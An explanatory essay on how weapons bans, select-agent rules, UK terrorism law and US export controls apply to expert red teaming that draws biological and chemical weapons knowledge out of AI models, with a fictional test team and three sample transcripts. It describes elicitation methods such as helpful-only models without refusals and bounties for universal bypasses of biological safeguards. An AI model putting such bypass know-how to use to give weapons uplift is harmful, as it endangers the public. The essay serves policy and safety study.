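# Legal and information-hazard limits on drawing weapons knowledge out of AI models

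## What expert testers draw out of AI models, and which rules it touches

In expert red teaming, specialists try to make an AI model give harmful help so that its developer can measure and reduce the risk. For biological and chemical weapons, the specialists are virologists, microbiologists, chemists and people who have worked in weapons defence. A successful test produces harmful text that somebody then has to store, grade, show to colleagues and describe in a report. Laws that long predate language models may apply to each of those steps.

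### Why companies pay people to look for dangerous answers

Between June and August 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI all disclosed that their advanced models showed biological expertise that often exceeded that of human experts (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025, *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity*). But a high score on a biology quiz does not show whether a model would help an attacker. That depends on *uplift*, how much more a person can do with a model than without it, and measuring it requires human participants.

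Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports one such measurement. Participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and the other also had Claude, Anthropic's model, with its safeguards removed. Biodefence experts graded the plans. Those written with Claude Opus 4 scored much higher and contained substantially fewer critical failures. This trial tested only written plans. Anthropic saw no evidence of uplift in a 2024 pilot of basic laboratory work, though with eight participants the pilot could not show much either way.

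Real users have also tried to use AI models for research that could have led to biological weapons. Anthropic (2026) described such attempts by unnamed actors in a threat intelligence report on misuse of its models between December 2025 and August 2026, according to the radio station WDBO.

Companies use test results to decide what to do with a model. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 (the safety document that accompanies a release) uses two thresholds. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make a known kind of weapon. Anthropic is not certain that Mythos 5.1 crosses it, but acts as though it does, with real-time filters, limits on access and protection against theft of the model. The higher threshold concerns new weapons, and a model crosses it if it can replace one of the few specialists in the world whom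 a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 does not cross this higher threshold.

### How a weak attempt gives false comfort

A refusal shows that a model's refusal training worked on that occasion, but it shows little about what the model would write if someone got around that training, or stole the model and removed that training. Anthropic found that refusals lowered Mythos 5.1's scores in red teaming, so it generally gave its testers an earlier *helpful-only* version, meaning one without trained refusals. Even that version sometimes refused. *Elicitation* is the whole effort of getting a model to show the most it can do, whether by prompting, tools, further training or removing refusals.

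It takes skill. Some of the testers of Mythos 5.1 were science fellows on Anthropic's own staff, who reported that they had to lean on their subject knowledge to frame questions that drew out anything useful. The outside experts did not agree with each other either. They scored uplift from 0, for nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search, to 4, for rare insights of the kind a world-leading expert might give. The biologists' median was 2, which stands for specific information that saves an expert meaningful time. Two chemists found the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and a third gave it 0. Had Anthropic hired only the third, it might have concluded that the model was useless to a chemist with bad intentions. (Perhaps the third was right and the other two were easily impressed. Three people cannot settle that.)

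In its July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic called elicitation "challenging and error-prone" even for expert researchers with long experience of language models. It ran no expert red teaming on Opus 5, on the ground that the model did not advance beyond Mythos 5. It relied on automated tests and reported the highest score that any version of the model reached, which is sensible when estimating the most a model could do.

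Testers can make their work less dangerous by using a *proxy task*, a harmless task chosen because success at it indicates ability at a dangerous one. *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models* (Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to distrust proxy tasks. Less laboratory information is public about tightly controlled pathogens than about ordinary ones, but a good deal is public about the history of the controlled ones as weapons. A model may therefore have learned about the two groups quite differently, and testers can't assume that it is worse with the dangerous group. Testers who want dependable results so have a reason to use tasks closer to the dangerous ones, which makes their records more dangerous too.

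### What a test leaves behind

In a single pilot, Ackerman and colleagues ran 1,010 questions and instructions about bacterial weapons through an open-source model and ended with 942 pairs of prompt and response worth grading. Fifteen experts each took roughly 200 to 400 pairs and rated every response for accuracy, completeness, novelty, the likelihood that an ordinary user would accept it, and the hazard it would pose to the public if released.

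The *prompts* also contain knowledge. An expert's question can reveal which step of a process is hard, and a prompt that got past a safeguard may work again. The *transcript* is the stored record of the prompts and the model's answers. It may cover a single exchange or a long run in which the model used tools over many steps.

*Expert gradings* of a model's answers can be more sensitive than the answers themselves. Reviewers of Mythos 5.1 caught order-of-magnitude errors, and yield and dose figures that turned out to be guesses. A reader without training cannot spot these mistakes alone, but can if an expert has marked which answers are accurate and which are wrong.

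*Question sets* remain in use after a test because their purpose is to compare one model with the next. The set by Ackerman and colleagues names real pathogens but comes without model answers, which they think lowers the hazard of naming them. One version replaces each organism's name with a placeholder.

Anyone who holds a helpful-only or retrained model left over from testing can produce new transcripts at will. The position of such models under US export law changed during 2026. On June 12 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's own employees in the United States, could have access to its Mythos and Fable models, reportedly because of concerns about hacking, not biology. A second letter, on June 26, exempted Anthropic's foreign staff and certain trusted partners for Mythos 5, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department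 Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*. Access to Fable returned on July 1, and nothing about the episode appeared in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, as The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* notes. A separate rule, effective November 19, 2026, removes the control-list entry for the weights of advanced models (the numbers that make up a trained model), according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). A company with a helpful-only model on its servers therefore has no dedicated list entry to check, but could still receive a letter restricting access.

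The *reports* come last. Anthropic (2025) redacted parts of a pilot risk report but showed the full version to an internal review team and to METR, an independent evaluator. It made some of the redactions because it expected the text to add directly to the risk of misuse. Ackerman and colleagues withheld the name of the model they had tested because it refused so rarely that they thought naming it might be a hazard.

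### Four kinds of rule

Discussions of this work often conflate rules that apply under different conditions. Weapons bans depend on the purpose of the work. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, with the national criminal laws that implement them, forbid people to make or acquire such weapons or to help others do so. Both treaties rest on a *general purpose criterion*: they ban agents and chemicals by intended purpose instead of by list, so having the same agent can be lawful for vaccine research and criminal for weapons work.

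Controls on physical materials depend on possession. In the United States, the Federal Select Agent Program allows only registered and vetted holders to have certain pathogens and toxins, called *select agents*. *Catching bugs* (Anderson-Samways and Acharya, 2023) examines the program for lessons for AI regulation. A company that tests a model only with text has no select agents to register, so these rules could apply only if it started checking the model's answers in a laboratory.

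Controls on passing information to foreigners depend on what the information is and who receives it. The United States has two sets of these controls. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover civilian items and information that also have military uses. The State Department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls (DDTC) runs the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover defence items and their technical data. Both cover knowledge as well as objects. For example, *Using Export Controls to Reduce Biorisk* cites the EAR's entries for organisms and toxins along with an entry for the related technology. Both also treat the release of controlled information to a foreign national inside the United States as an export, known as a *deemed export*. Neither covers information that is already available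 to the public. This exemption is called the *published exclusion*, or "public domain" in the ITAR. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* explains that the same rules apply whether an engineer or a model wrote the text, because the definitions depend on what the information can be used for.

Whether information can be classified depends mostly on the government's connection to it. Executive Order 13526, of 2009, lets US officials classify information only if the government owns it, controls it or had it produced. A company that tests its own model without government involvement therefore does not normally create classified information, even if the model's output is alarming. Nuclear weapons design is the exception, because the Atomic Energy Act makes it secret no matter who writes it down. Testing can also create classified information if a government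 agency gives the testers intelligence about what real groups are trying to do, or writes test questions based on it.

*Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation* (Smith, Brockmann and Bromley, 2026) likewise treats laboratory oversight and export controls as separate functions of the regime against biological weapons. The categories overlap in one place. The EAR are export regulations, but they also forbid US persons to support biological weapons work anywhere in the world without authorization.

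### Dangerous and illegal are different things

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term *information hazard* in 2011 for a risk that arises from the spread of true information. The definition is based on consequences, not law, so whether a text is hazardous doesn't determine whether it is legal to hold or share.

An American tester might get a model to assemble public findings into a clear and correct guide, then show it to an American colleague for safety purposes. This involves no weapons purpose, physical agent, foreign recipient or government secret, yet the guide may be more dangerous than any other document the organisation holds. By contrast, a vaccine maker may need a licence before it shows its unpublished notes on growing a listed organism to a trusted employee from certain countries, even if the notes are of no use to an attacker.

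Export law can treat the same information differently depending on the recipient's nationality and location. Just Security gives three examples: sharing it with a Canadian in Canada may need no licence, sharing it with a South African in the United States may count as a deemed export, and sharing it with a Russian in Russia may be prohibited outright. The information is equally accurate in each case, and how dangerous it is depends on the recipient's skill and intentions, which nationality indicates only roughly at best.

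### A fictional case

A US company is about to release a new model and wants to know how much it could help someone who wanted a biological or chemical weapon. An American leads the test team. She works with a Canadian virologist in the company's San Francisco office and a chemist whose country is outside the Australia Group, a 43-member body that coordinates chemical and biological export controls. Neither the virologist nor the chemist has a green card, which matters because US export law treats permanent residents much like citizens. The team uses a helpful-only version of the model. It shares results with a tester at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government body that tests frontier models, and a contractor stores the logs. Everyone acts in good faith, and nobody makes anything in a laboratory.

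The team keeps three transcripts:

- **Transcript A** restates what a standard textbook already contains. On Anthropic's scale an expert would give it 0.
- **Transcript B** combines facts scattered across many public sources into new guidance that none of them contains. An expert would give it 2 or 3.
- **Transcript C** concerns an agent modified for military use, which is the kind of biological agent that the ITAR cover.

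It is ordinary for testers to come from many countries. Before launching GPT-4o in 2024, OpenAI worked with more than 100 outside testers whose backgrounds spanned 29 countries, according to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. The story includes a contractor because outside firms are a known weak point. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological filters did not run on platforms used by about 50,000 people vetted by outside vendors. Those people held some 133 million exchanges with its models. The same setting turned off both the blocking and the record of flagged traffic, so Anthropic had to go back through the raw transcripts to find out what had happened. It found no clearly concerning misuse.

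People hold five competing views on what a team like this may do and how it should work. One is that the weapons bans apply to hostile purposes, so people who draw out dangerous text to prevent its use do not break them. Export lawyers reply that good faith is no exemption from export rules, and that the company may need a licence before the virologist, the chemist or the British tester reads a controlled transcript. Some who worry about information hazards think red teaming can create the hazard it looks for, by turning a model's unused ability into a document that somebody can steal. Advocates for independent testers want legal protection for good-faith work and open publication of results, since otherwise the public has only the companies' word. Others want governments to run or host the most sensitive tests, because governments already have secure facilities, vetted staff and knowledge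 of real threats.

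## The view that weapons bans do not reach good-faith testing

People who think the weapons bans do not apply to expert red teams can give two separate reasons. One is that a transcript is only text, not a weapon, and the other is that the testers want it for a peaceful purpose, to prevent attacks. Having two reasons strengthens the view, because a court that rejected one could still accept the other. But each reason fails in some situations that a red team could face in practice.

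### Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention

Article I contains the general purpose criterion. Each country that joins promises never to "develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain" two classes of things.

The first class is microbial or other biological agents and toxins, which are physical things: germs, infectious parts of germs, and poisons that living things make. The phrase "whatever their origin or method of production" extends the ban to new ones, so it covers a pathogen that someone designed with an AI model as well as one from a sick animal. The words "of types and in quantities" limit the ban to types and quantities that have no justification for preventive, protective or other peaceful purposes. A vaccine maker can justify a few vials of a dangerous strain, but probably not a tank of it. The test is whether a peaceful purpose justifies what someone holds,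 so good intentions alone are not enough.

The second class is weapons, equipment and means of delivery "designed to use such agents or toxins for hostile purposes or in ...". This clause has no exception for protective work.

Neither class includes knowledge. The drafters could have added it, because they wrote about information elsewhere in the same treaty. In Article X, countries undertake to facilitate the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and "scientific and technological information" for the peaceful use of biological agents. A lawyer for the testers would make a good deal of that contrast. (Article X is a promise between governments, though, so a tester can't use it to demand permission to share anything.)

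In *Redefining Biological Weapons*, an essay for a student and early-career competition, Borkar, Kumar and Connors (2025) treat the same omission as a defect. They propose adding "digital systems" and "computer code" to the treaty's definition, which suggests they do not think it covers them now. Even their wording would apply only to code meant for hostile purposes or armed conflict, so it would not cover a red team's transcript.

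The main difficulty for this view is the word "develop" in Article I. The treaty neither defines the word nor mentions research. Developing a pathogen starts with planning, so one could argue that a written design is an early stage of development. If so, the tester can no longer defend herself by saying she has only text, and has to rely on her purpose in testing.

Governments have relied on defensive purpose before, to justify projects much closer to what weapons bans prohibit. In September 2001 *The New York Times* revealed that US agencies had been studying biological weapons by building parts of them. The Pentagon had set up a small production plant with equipment from the open market, to learn whether terrorists could do the same unnoticed, and had made only harmless stand-ins for a pathogen. The CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet bomblet. Officials called all of it defensive.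 Critics replied that the bomblet violated Article I, since the clause on means of delivery contains no protective exception. That objection was much weaker against the production plant, which was in effect a physical version of a proxy task, and it is weaker still against a transcript from an AI test.

### Assistance, and the duty to pass national laws

The treaty does cover information, through Article III. Countries promise there not to transfer the banned items to any recipient, and "not in any way to assist" a state, a group of states or an international organization to make or acquire them. Advice is a form of assistance, so a government that sent model transcripts to another country's weapons program would break the treaty even if it sent no germs. But advice counts as assistance only if someone is making or acquiring a weapon, and a red team that reports to a model's developer is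 not helping anyone do that.

Treaties bind states, so no prosecutor can charge a virologist under Article I. But Article IV requires each country to "prohibit and prevent" the banned activities on its territory and anywhere else under its control, and she is subject to whatever criminal law her country passed as a result. A country can go beyond this minimum and punish people for holding dangerous information, as the United Kingdom does under a law against terrorism.

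### The Chemical Weapons Convention is wider on assistance

Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention also defines chemical weapons by purpose. A toxic chemical, or a precursor used to make one, is a chemical weapon "except where intended for purposes not prohibited" by the treaty, as long as the types and quantities fit those purposes. Permitted purposes include research and protection against chemical weapons. The definition also covers munitions and equipment specifically designed for use with them, but it does not mention information.

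A Swiss government institute asked a drug-discovery company to look into how others might misuse its software. The software proposed 40,000 toxic molecules in under six hours. Chaudhry and Klein (2024), in *Chemical & Biological Weapons and Artificial Intelligence*, a briefing for the Future of Life Institute, describe the results as thousands of novel chemical weapons. Under Article II, however, a weapon requires an actual chemical and a hostile purpose, and the company had only a list of structures and a protective purpose. Most of the new compounds were on no government's watch list, so a ban that worked only by list would have missed them. The purpose criterion would apply as soon as someone made one to hurt people.

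The treaty also keeps lists of chemicals alongside the criterion. It allows Schedule 1 chemicals, which have few uses outside weapons, only for research, medical, pharmaceutical and protective purposes, and it caps the amount each country may hold. So a chemist who wanted to check a model's answer with a Schedule 1 chemical would need official permission as well as a good reason.

Article I(1)(d) of the Chemical Weapons Convention forbids countries to assist, encourage or induce "anyone", in any way, to do what the treaty prohibits. The corresponding clause in the Biological Weapons Convention refers to assisting states and international organizations. Review conferences of its member countries have read that treaty's ban on transfers to cover recipients at every level, including individuals, but the chemical treaty covers individuals in the assistance clause itself. Article VII of the chemical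 treaty also requires each country to pass criminal laws that apply to everyone on its territory and to its own nationals abroad. A team that tests for both kinds of weapon therefore has somewhat more reason to worry about who receives its chemical transcripts than its biological ones.

### What diplomats and their advisers have said about AI

States could change how they read these texts. Successive review conferences of the Biological Weapons Convention have declared that Article I applies to all relevant scientific and technological developments. These declarations are weak support for treating AI output as covered, because they extend the ban to new ways of making agents, not to descriptions of agents.

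Public statements in 2025 and 2026 treated AI mostly as a source of threats or as a tool for enforcing weapons treaties. In September 2025, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with an AI verification system. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, had a temporary working group on AI under its Scientific Advisory Board.

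The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), which advises governments but has no power over either treaty, held dialogues in 2026 on how science and technology could strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention. These ranged from scientific advice to practical tools, according to Lopez Conte (2026), in *UNIDIR advances dialogue on science and technology for the Biological Weapons Convention*. Khotcholava (2026), in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, argues that new measures must cover AI-enabled risks along with threats to agriculture and materiel. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US non-profit, writes in *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) that the treaty's future depends on whether prevention can match the pace of biological innovation.

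None of these statements classifies a transcript as a weapon or exempts testers. The member countries could adopt a shared interpretation at their next review conference, due by the end of 2027.

### The crimes that bind testers

A tester in the United States has to consider four federal statutes. A tester in Britain has to consider the Biological Weapons Act 1974 and the Chemical Weapons Act 1996, which implement the two treaties there, and section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000.

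| Law | Act | State of mind | Defence or exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 U.S.C. 175(a) | Developing, making, holding or passing on a biological agent, toxin or delivery system for use as a weapon, or assisting a foreign state or any organization to do so | Knowledge, with a weapons purpose | Preventive, protective, bona fide research and other peaceful purposes do not count as use as a weapon |
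| 18 U.S.C. 175(b) | Possessing an agent, toxin or delivery system of a type or quantity that no peaceful purpose reasonably justifies | Knowledge of possession; prosecutors need not prove a hostile purpose | The same purposes, if they reasonably justify the type and quantity |
| 18 U.S.C. 175b | Possessing a select agent without the required registration, or passing one to an unregistered person; possession or shipment by "restricted persons", such as fugitives | Knowledge; for transfers, reasonable cause to believe that the recipient lacks registration is enough | Registration or a regulatory exemption; a good purpose alone does not help |
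| 18 U.S.C. 229 | Making, holding, passing on or using a chemical weapon, or assisting or inducing any person to do so | Knowledge | Peaceful and protective purposes, if the type and quantity fit them |
| 18 U.S.C. 842(p) | Teaching people to make or use a weapon of mass destruction, or distributing information about how to do it | Intent that the information serve a federal crime of violence, or knowledge that the recipient intends such a use | No separate defence; without that intent or knowledge there is no offence |
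| Terrorism Act 2000, section 58 (UK) | Recording, possessing or viewing online information likely to be useful to a terrorist | Knowledge of having the record and of the kind of information in it; prosecutors need not prove a terrorist purpose | Reasonable excuse, which includes journalism and academic research |

Section 842(p) supports the testers' view better than any other US law because it is about information. It covers the distribution "by any means" of information about making or using biological and chemical weapons, in whole or in part, and this description closely fits the transcript of a successful test. Congress passed it in 1999, two years after the Justice Department studied how far the Constitution allows the government to punish people for publishing bomb-making instructions. The resulting crime requires either intent or knowledge of a particular recipient's plans, and a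 tester who sends her findings to a safety team has neither.

The Supreme Court has also declined to read the chemical weapons statute broadly. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), prosecutors had charged a woman under section 229 for putting irritating chemicals on a rival's car, mailbox and front door. The Court held that the statute did not cover such an ordinary, local crime. A prosecutor applying the statute to a safety tester's notes would have to explain why a court should read it more broadly in the tester's case.

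Good faith gives less protection under section 175(b), which punishes knowing possession that a peaceful purpose does not reasonably justify. *Knowledge Graph Analysis of Legal Understanding and Violations in LLMs* (Jha, Salinas and Morstatter, 2025) describes proof of intent as essential to an offence under section 175. That is right about making or holding something for use as a weapon, but too simple for subsection (b). A researcher who sincerely wanted to protect people could be guilty if she kept far more of a pathogen than her work required. The tester is safe from subsection (b) mainly because she possesses no pathogen. If she did possess one, her good purpose would help only if it justified the amount.

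Section 58 works differently from all the US laws. A transcript counts as a record, possessing it is enough for an offence, and the tester must supply the innocent explanation. In *R v G* (2009) the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that the information must by its nature call for an explanation, which excludes things like railway timetables. It also held that an excuse must be objectively reasonable, and it rejected the excuse of a man who had collected such material to annoy prison staff. Once a defendant has produced some evidence of an excuse, prosecutors must disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. Safety testing for a government institute looks like a very strong excuse, but a British tester, unlike an American one, still needs to have an excuse ready.

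### How anyone else would know the purpose

If the law turns on a tester's purpose, someone has to be able to establish that purpose, and a transcript is poor evidence of it. A tester posing as an attacker leaves a record that looks like an attacker's. Jha and colleagues had an open-weight model, Llama 3, write stories about violations of section 175 and then assess them. The model recognised the violation every time but judged the intent correctly in only 60% of cases. This was one older model assessing invented stories, so the result is weak evidence about courts or newer models. Still, one would expect intent to be harder to judge than the violation, since intent lies largely outside the text.

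Trained investigators also have trouble telling whether real users intend harm. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) reports that Anthropic described the people in its September 2026 misuse report as "working scientists" and did not say they intended harm.

A mistaken suspicion can put someone with a peaceful purpose through years of legal trouble. In 2004 the FBI investigated Steve Kurtz, an art professor in Buffalo, New York, who kept harmless bacteria for his exhibitions, and the subpoenas in the case cited section 175. The grand jury did not indict him for a weapons offence. Prosecutors charged him with fraud over how he had obtained the bacteria, and a judge threw out that case in 2008.

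A sensible red team writes down its purpose before testing starts, including who asked for the test, which decision depends on it, who may see the results, and when the team will stop. None of the US weapons statutes requires such a protocol, but a team that has one can use it as evidence of purpose that predates the dangerous text, while a tester working alone at home has only her own word. This matters more now that companies invite outsiders to test their safeguards. OpenAI's latest competition offers up to $50,000 for a universal way past ChatGPT's biological safeguards, according to the Congressional Research Service.

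### From a transcript to a laboratory

A tester who reads an alarming transcript will want to know whether the model is right. The surest way to find out is to try what the model described, but doing so changes her legal position more than anything else she could do.

*Anticipating Biological Risk* (Batalis, 2024) divides the path to a harmful pathogen into planning and physical execution. During planning, people gather information and write a protocol, which cannot infect anyone. Text-based red teaming involves only planning, and the select agent rules don't apply until execution begins.

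The Department of Health and Human Services administers the select agent rules for agents that threaten people (42 CFR part 73). The Department of Agriculture has parallel rules for agents that threaten plants (7 CFR part 331) and animals (9 CFR part 121). All three sets of rules govern possession, use and transfer, regardless of who funds the work. Batalis lists the Federal Select Agent Program as the only main federal oversight mechanism for biological research that does not depend on federal funding.

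The departments must review their lists at least every two years, so a laboratory has to check the current edition before it starts work. The lists cover named agents and toxins, genetically modified versions of listed agents, and some genetic material, including nucleic acids that can produce infectious forms of a listed virus. "Nucleic acids" here means physical molecules, so a person who stores a transcript containing a genetic sequence does not thereby possess a select agent. She may come to possess one if she has a company make the sequence into DNA and receives the product.

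A laboratory that confirms a transcript must therefore register if its work involves anything on the lists, unless an exemption applies. The FBI must first check the people who will have access. Some kinds of experiment need separate approval even at a registered laboratory. A team that can answer its question with a harmless stand-in avoids these requirements, so it has both a legal and a safety reason to use proxy tasks.

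The rules depend on lists, so they do not cover a dangerous new agent that is neither listed nor derived from a listed one. AI models could widen this gap. The Biological Weapons Convention and section 175 would still cover such an agent, because they depend on purpose and justification, but neither requires anyone to register before the work begins.

Section 73.11 requires registered laboratories' security plans to limit each user's access to files about select agents to what that person's job requires, and to change the access when the job changes. The plans must also protect networks against intruders and malicious code, and keep systems up to date. These controls may cover a transcript that enters such a laboratory as part of a select agent project, but they do not cover the copy on the AI company's own servers, which may be more complete.

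Good faith protects people much less once materials are involved. In January 2003 Thomas Butler, a plague researcher at Texas Tech University, reported that vials of plague bacteria were missing. Investigators went through his records. Prosecutors did not accuse him of wanting a weapon, but that December a jury convicted him on 47 counts. Most were about research money, and three concerned a parcel of plague samples he had sent to Tanzania, one of them for exporting the samples without a licence.

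### US policy on dual-use research

Dual-use research is legitimate work whose results other people could use to do harm. US policy on it used to come closer to covering text than it does now. According to the National Academies' account of a workshop on computational biology, the 2024 policy defined research of concern by whether it could provide "knowledge, information, products" or technologies open to misuse. Under that wording, information itself could be the result of concern.

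Research institutions had prepared for the 2024 policy to take effect on May 6, 2025. On May 5, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which gave the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy 120 days to revise or replace the policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The order, published by the White House as *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), mainly concerns research that makes pathogens more dangerous, and it describes the harm as widespread death and damage to public health. The replacement arrived on July 20, 2026, more than ten months late.

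The United States Government's (2026) new policy prohibits federal funding for what it calls dangerous gain-of-function research. It defines this as research *with a biological agent* that seeks, achieves or seriously risks one of seven outcomes, such as making the agent more harmful or harder to treat, and that could have significant negative consequences for society. Those consequences can include an information hazard, but the definition only covers research that involves an agent, and a red team's conversations with a model do not involve one.

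The policy does not prohibit purely computational research, including developing software and using software to design new biological agents, unless an "entity of concern" takes part. It applies once a proposal includes plans to create or modify an agent that came out of the computational work and would meet the definition. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) describes this as an attempt to separate high-risk research from work that is solely technological. The government drew the line where Batalis says planning becomes execution, though it has also promised an interagency group to monitor how AI and biology develop together.

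The exception for entities of concern covers research in a country of concern, and research outside the United States by an institution or individual of concern. A foreign chemist on an international team who works in San Francisco fits neither description, whatever his nationality. The exception could apply to a contractor who ran the same tests from a country of concern, if federal life sciences money paid for the work.

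The policy's binding rules do not apply to an AI company without federal funding. The government "strongly" encourages institutions without such funding to set up equivalent oversight for the kinds of research the policy describes, and warns that they may otherwise affect their eligibility for future funds. It concedes that stopping privately funded dangerous research would require new legislation, and says a working group will explore the options. The Congressional Research Service wrote in November 2026 that, apart from the select agent program, the United States has no overarching law on biosafety and biosecurity with enforceable penalties.

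The policy could still matter to the company if it hired a university to check a transcript. A university with federal life sciences funding must assess all its life sciences research against the new definitions, including privately funded work. Every year, it must report any privately funded work that is potentially dangerous gain-of-function research to its main federal funder. If it breaks the rules, it may lose its current funding and be ineligible for more for up to five years. The university may therefore need to go through a committee before it can do even a quick private check.

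Two newer measures add to what the partner would have to do. A draft policy from the National Institutes of Health (NIH, 2026) would extend biosafety oversight at the institutions it funds beyond genetically engineered material to natural pathogens and toxins. Since November 5, 2026, national policy has required recipients of federal life sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers that check customers and orders. The Congressional Research Service notes that the duties fall on suppliers and customers, not necessarily on AI model developers.

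The official summary, ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), says that the government does not intend to impede anyone's ability to conduct or publish basic or applied research. This slightly strengthens the testers' case, but the policy does not change the export regulations, so permission under one does not grant permission under the other.

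### A suspicious colleague and a leak

Suppose the leader of the fictional team begins to suspect the chemist. The chemist has been asking for transcripts he does not need for his work and copying them to a private drive. He may be ambitious, careless, or dangerous.

His liability depends on what he intends and does. A transcript isn't a weapon in his hands either, but section 175 also covers attempts and conspiracies, and a transcript alongside an order for equipment could help prove one of those. The leader's liability depends on what she knows. Section 842(p) applies if she gives him information knowing that he intends to use it for a violent federal crime. Another statute, 18 U.S.C. 2339A, forbids giving expert advice or assistance while knowing or intending that it will be used for certain crimes, including those in sections 175 and 229.

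A leader who suspects the chemist of planning an attack does not yet know that he is, but she cannot protect herself by refusing to find out. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the Supreme Court drew on criminal law and treated a person as knowing a fact if she believed it highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it. A leader who told her staff to stop sending her the access logs would be in a worse position than one who read them. The leader should cut off the chemist's access while someone investigates. Her good purpose was a complete defense before she suspected him, but it does not excuse her if she keeps supplying a man she has come to believe is planning an attack.

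A leak causes the opposite problem, because the law does very little. Suppose the contractor leaves the logs on an open server and a stranger downloads transcript B. Nobody at the company or the contractor has committed an offence under sections 175, 229 or 842(p), because nobody there intended a crime or knew of the stranger's plans, and carelessness is not enough under any of those sections. The stranger might commit an offence under section 58 if he were in Britain, and in the United States his liability would depend on what he did next.

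Supporters of the view can fairly say that laws about purpose should work this way. A criminal law that treated a misconfigured server as a weapons offence would frighten off the people companies need for testing. But the weapons bans therefore set no standard for storing a transcript, such as encryption, access logs or deletion after a fixed period. A registered laboratory must protect a routine file about its freezers more carefully than these statutes require an AI company to protect transcript B. The company may have duties under contracts or face a lawsuit if someone gets hurt, but those duties vary from one company to the next.

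### Transcripts A, B and C

The team can show Transcript A, the textbook material, to all its members without worrying about a weapons ban. The transcript contains no agent, the team has a protective purpose, and the information probably does not call for the kind of explanation that section 58 requires.

The US weapons statutes do not grade information by how much it would help an attacker, so they treat transcript B, the new guidance, the same as transcript A, although B is far more dangerous. The difference matters in Britain, where the tester at UK AISI probably does hold a record of the kind that section 58 describes and so relies on her excuse. Her institute should put her assignment in writing and make sure that she doesn't keep a private copy of the record after the assignment ends.

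If the team wanted to test transcript B in a laboratory, it would first have to check the materials against the select agent lists. It would also have to ask whether a protective purpose justified making the agent, and in that quantity. Wanting to see whether the model was right may justify a small experiment with a harmless organism, but it would be a poor justification for making a working version of what weapons bans are meant to prevent.

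Sections 175 and 229 do not forbid the team to hold transcript C, because it only describes a military agent and the team wants it for protection, though its military subject may make it seem the document most likely to break a weapons ban. Section 842(p) does not forbid the leader to send it to Britain for a safety review. None of this amounts to permission under the ITAR, and a licensing officer will want to know who the recipient is before considering anyone's good intentions.

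## The view that export controls do reach testing

Good intentions matter much less under export law than under the weapons bans. Bloomfield and colleagues, two of whom are former State Department attorneys, argued in December 2025 that American companies could therefore break the law through ordinary safety testing, even if they tested only inside the United States.

On this view, a successful test produces information about making controlled agents. The company keeps its results confidential, so it generally can't rely on the exclusion for published information. Many of the best biosecurity experts are foreign nationals, and showing them the information is an export even in a San Francisco office. Many such exports need a licence, which can take a month or more, while companies try to finish their evaluations in weeks. A company that has not planned ahead must then delay its release, test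 without its foreign experts, or take the legal risk.

The regulations support most of this. But the ITAR cover less biological information than some of the authors' examples suggest, and the EAR may require more licences than the authors say.

### "Technology" under the EAR

The EAR define "technology" as information necessary for the development, production or use of an item, or for certain other activities such as repairing it. A note in the Commerce Control List, which sets out the items the EAR single out for control, limits the licence requirement to technology "required" for a listed item. "Required" technology is the part that is peculiarly responsible for the features that put the item on the list. So general advice on laboratory technique is not controlled just because somebody could apply it to a listed organism.

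Entry 1C351 on the list covers pathogens and toxins that harm people and animals, 1C353 covers genetic elements and genetically modified organisms, 1C354 covers plant pathogens, and 1C350 covers chemicals that can be made into chemical weapons. Entry 1E001 covers the technology for developing or producing all of these. For example, Bloomfield and colleagues say that a company's proprietary information about producing Nipah virus or ricin falls under the EAR.

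A reviewer can easily check whether a transcript concerns a listed agent, but will find it much harder to decide whether it contains enough specific information to count as technology for making that agent. The model's mistakes add to the difficulty. Instructions that don't work are arguably not "necessary" for producing anything, but the reviewer may not know that they don't work. An expert who corrects them may also turn an uncontrolled transcript into a controlled one, so a company should classify the copy with the expert's corrections separately from the original.

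### "Technical data" under the ITAR

The equivalent term in the ITAR is "technical data". The Code of Federal Regulations' *Technical data* section defines it as information required for activities such as designing, producing, operating, testing or modifying a defence article. The definition excludes general scientific principles that schools and universities commonly teach, information in the public domain, and basic descriptions of what a defence article is for.

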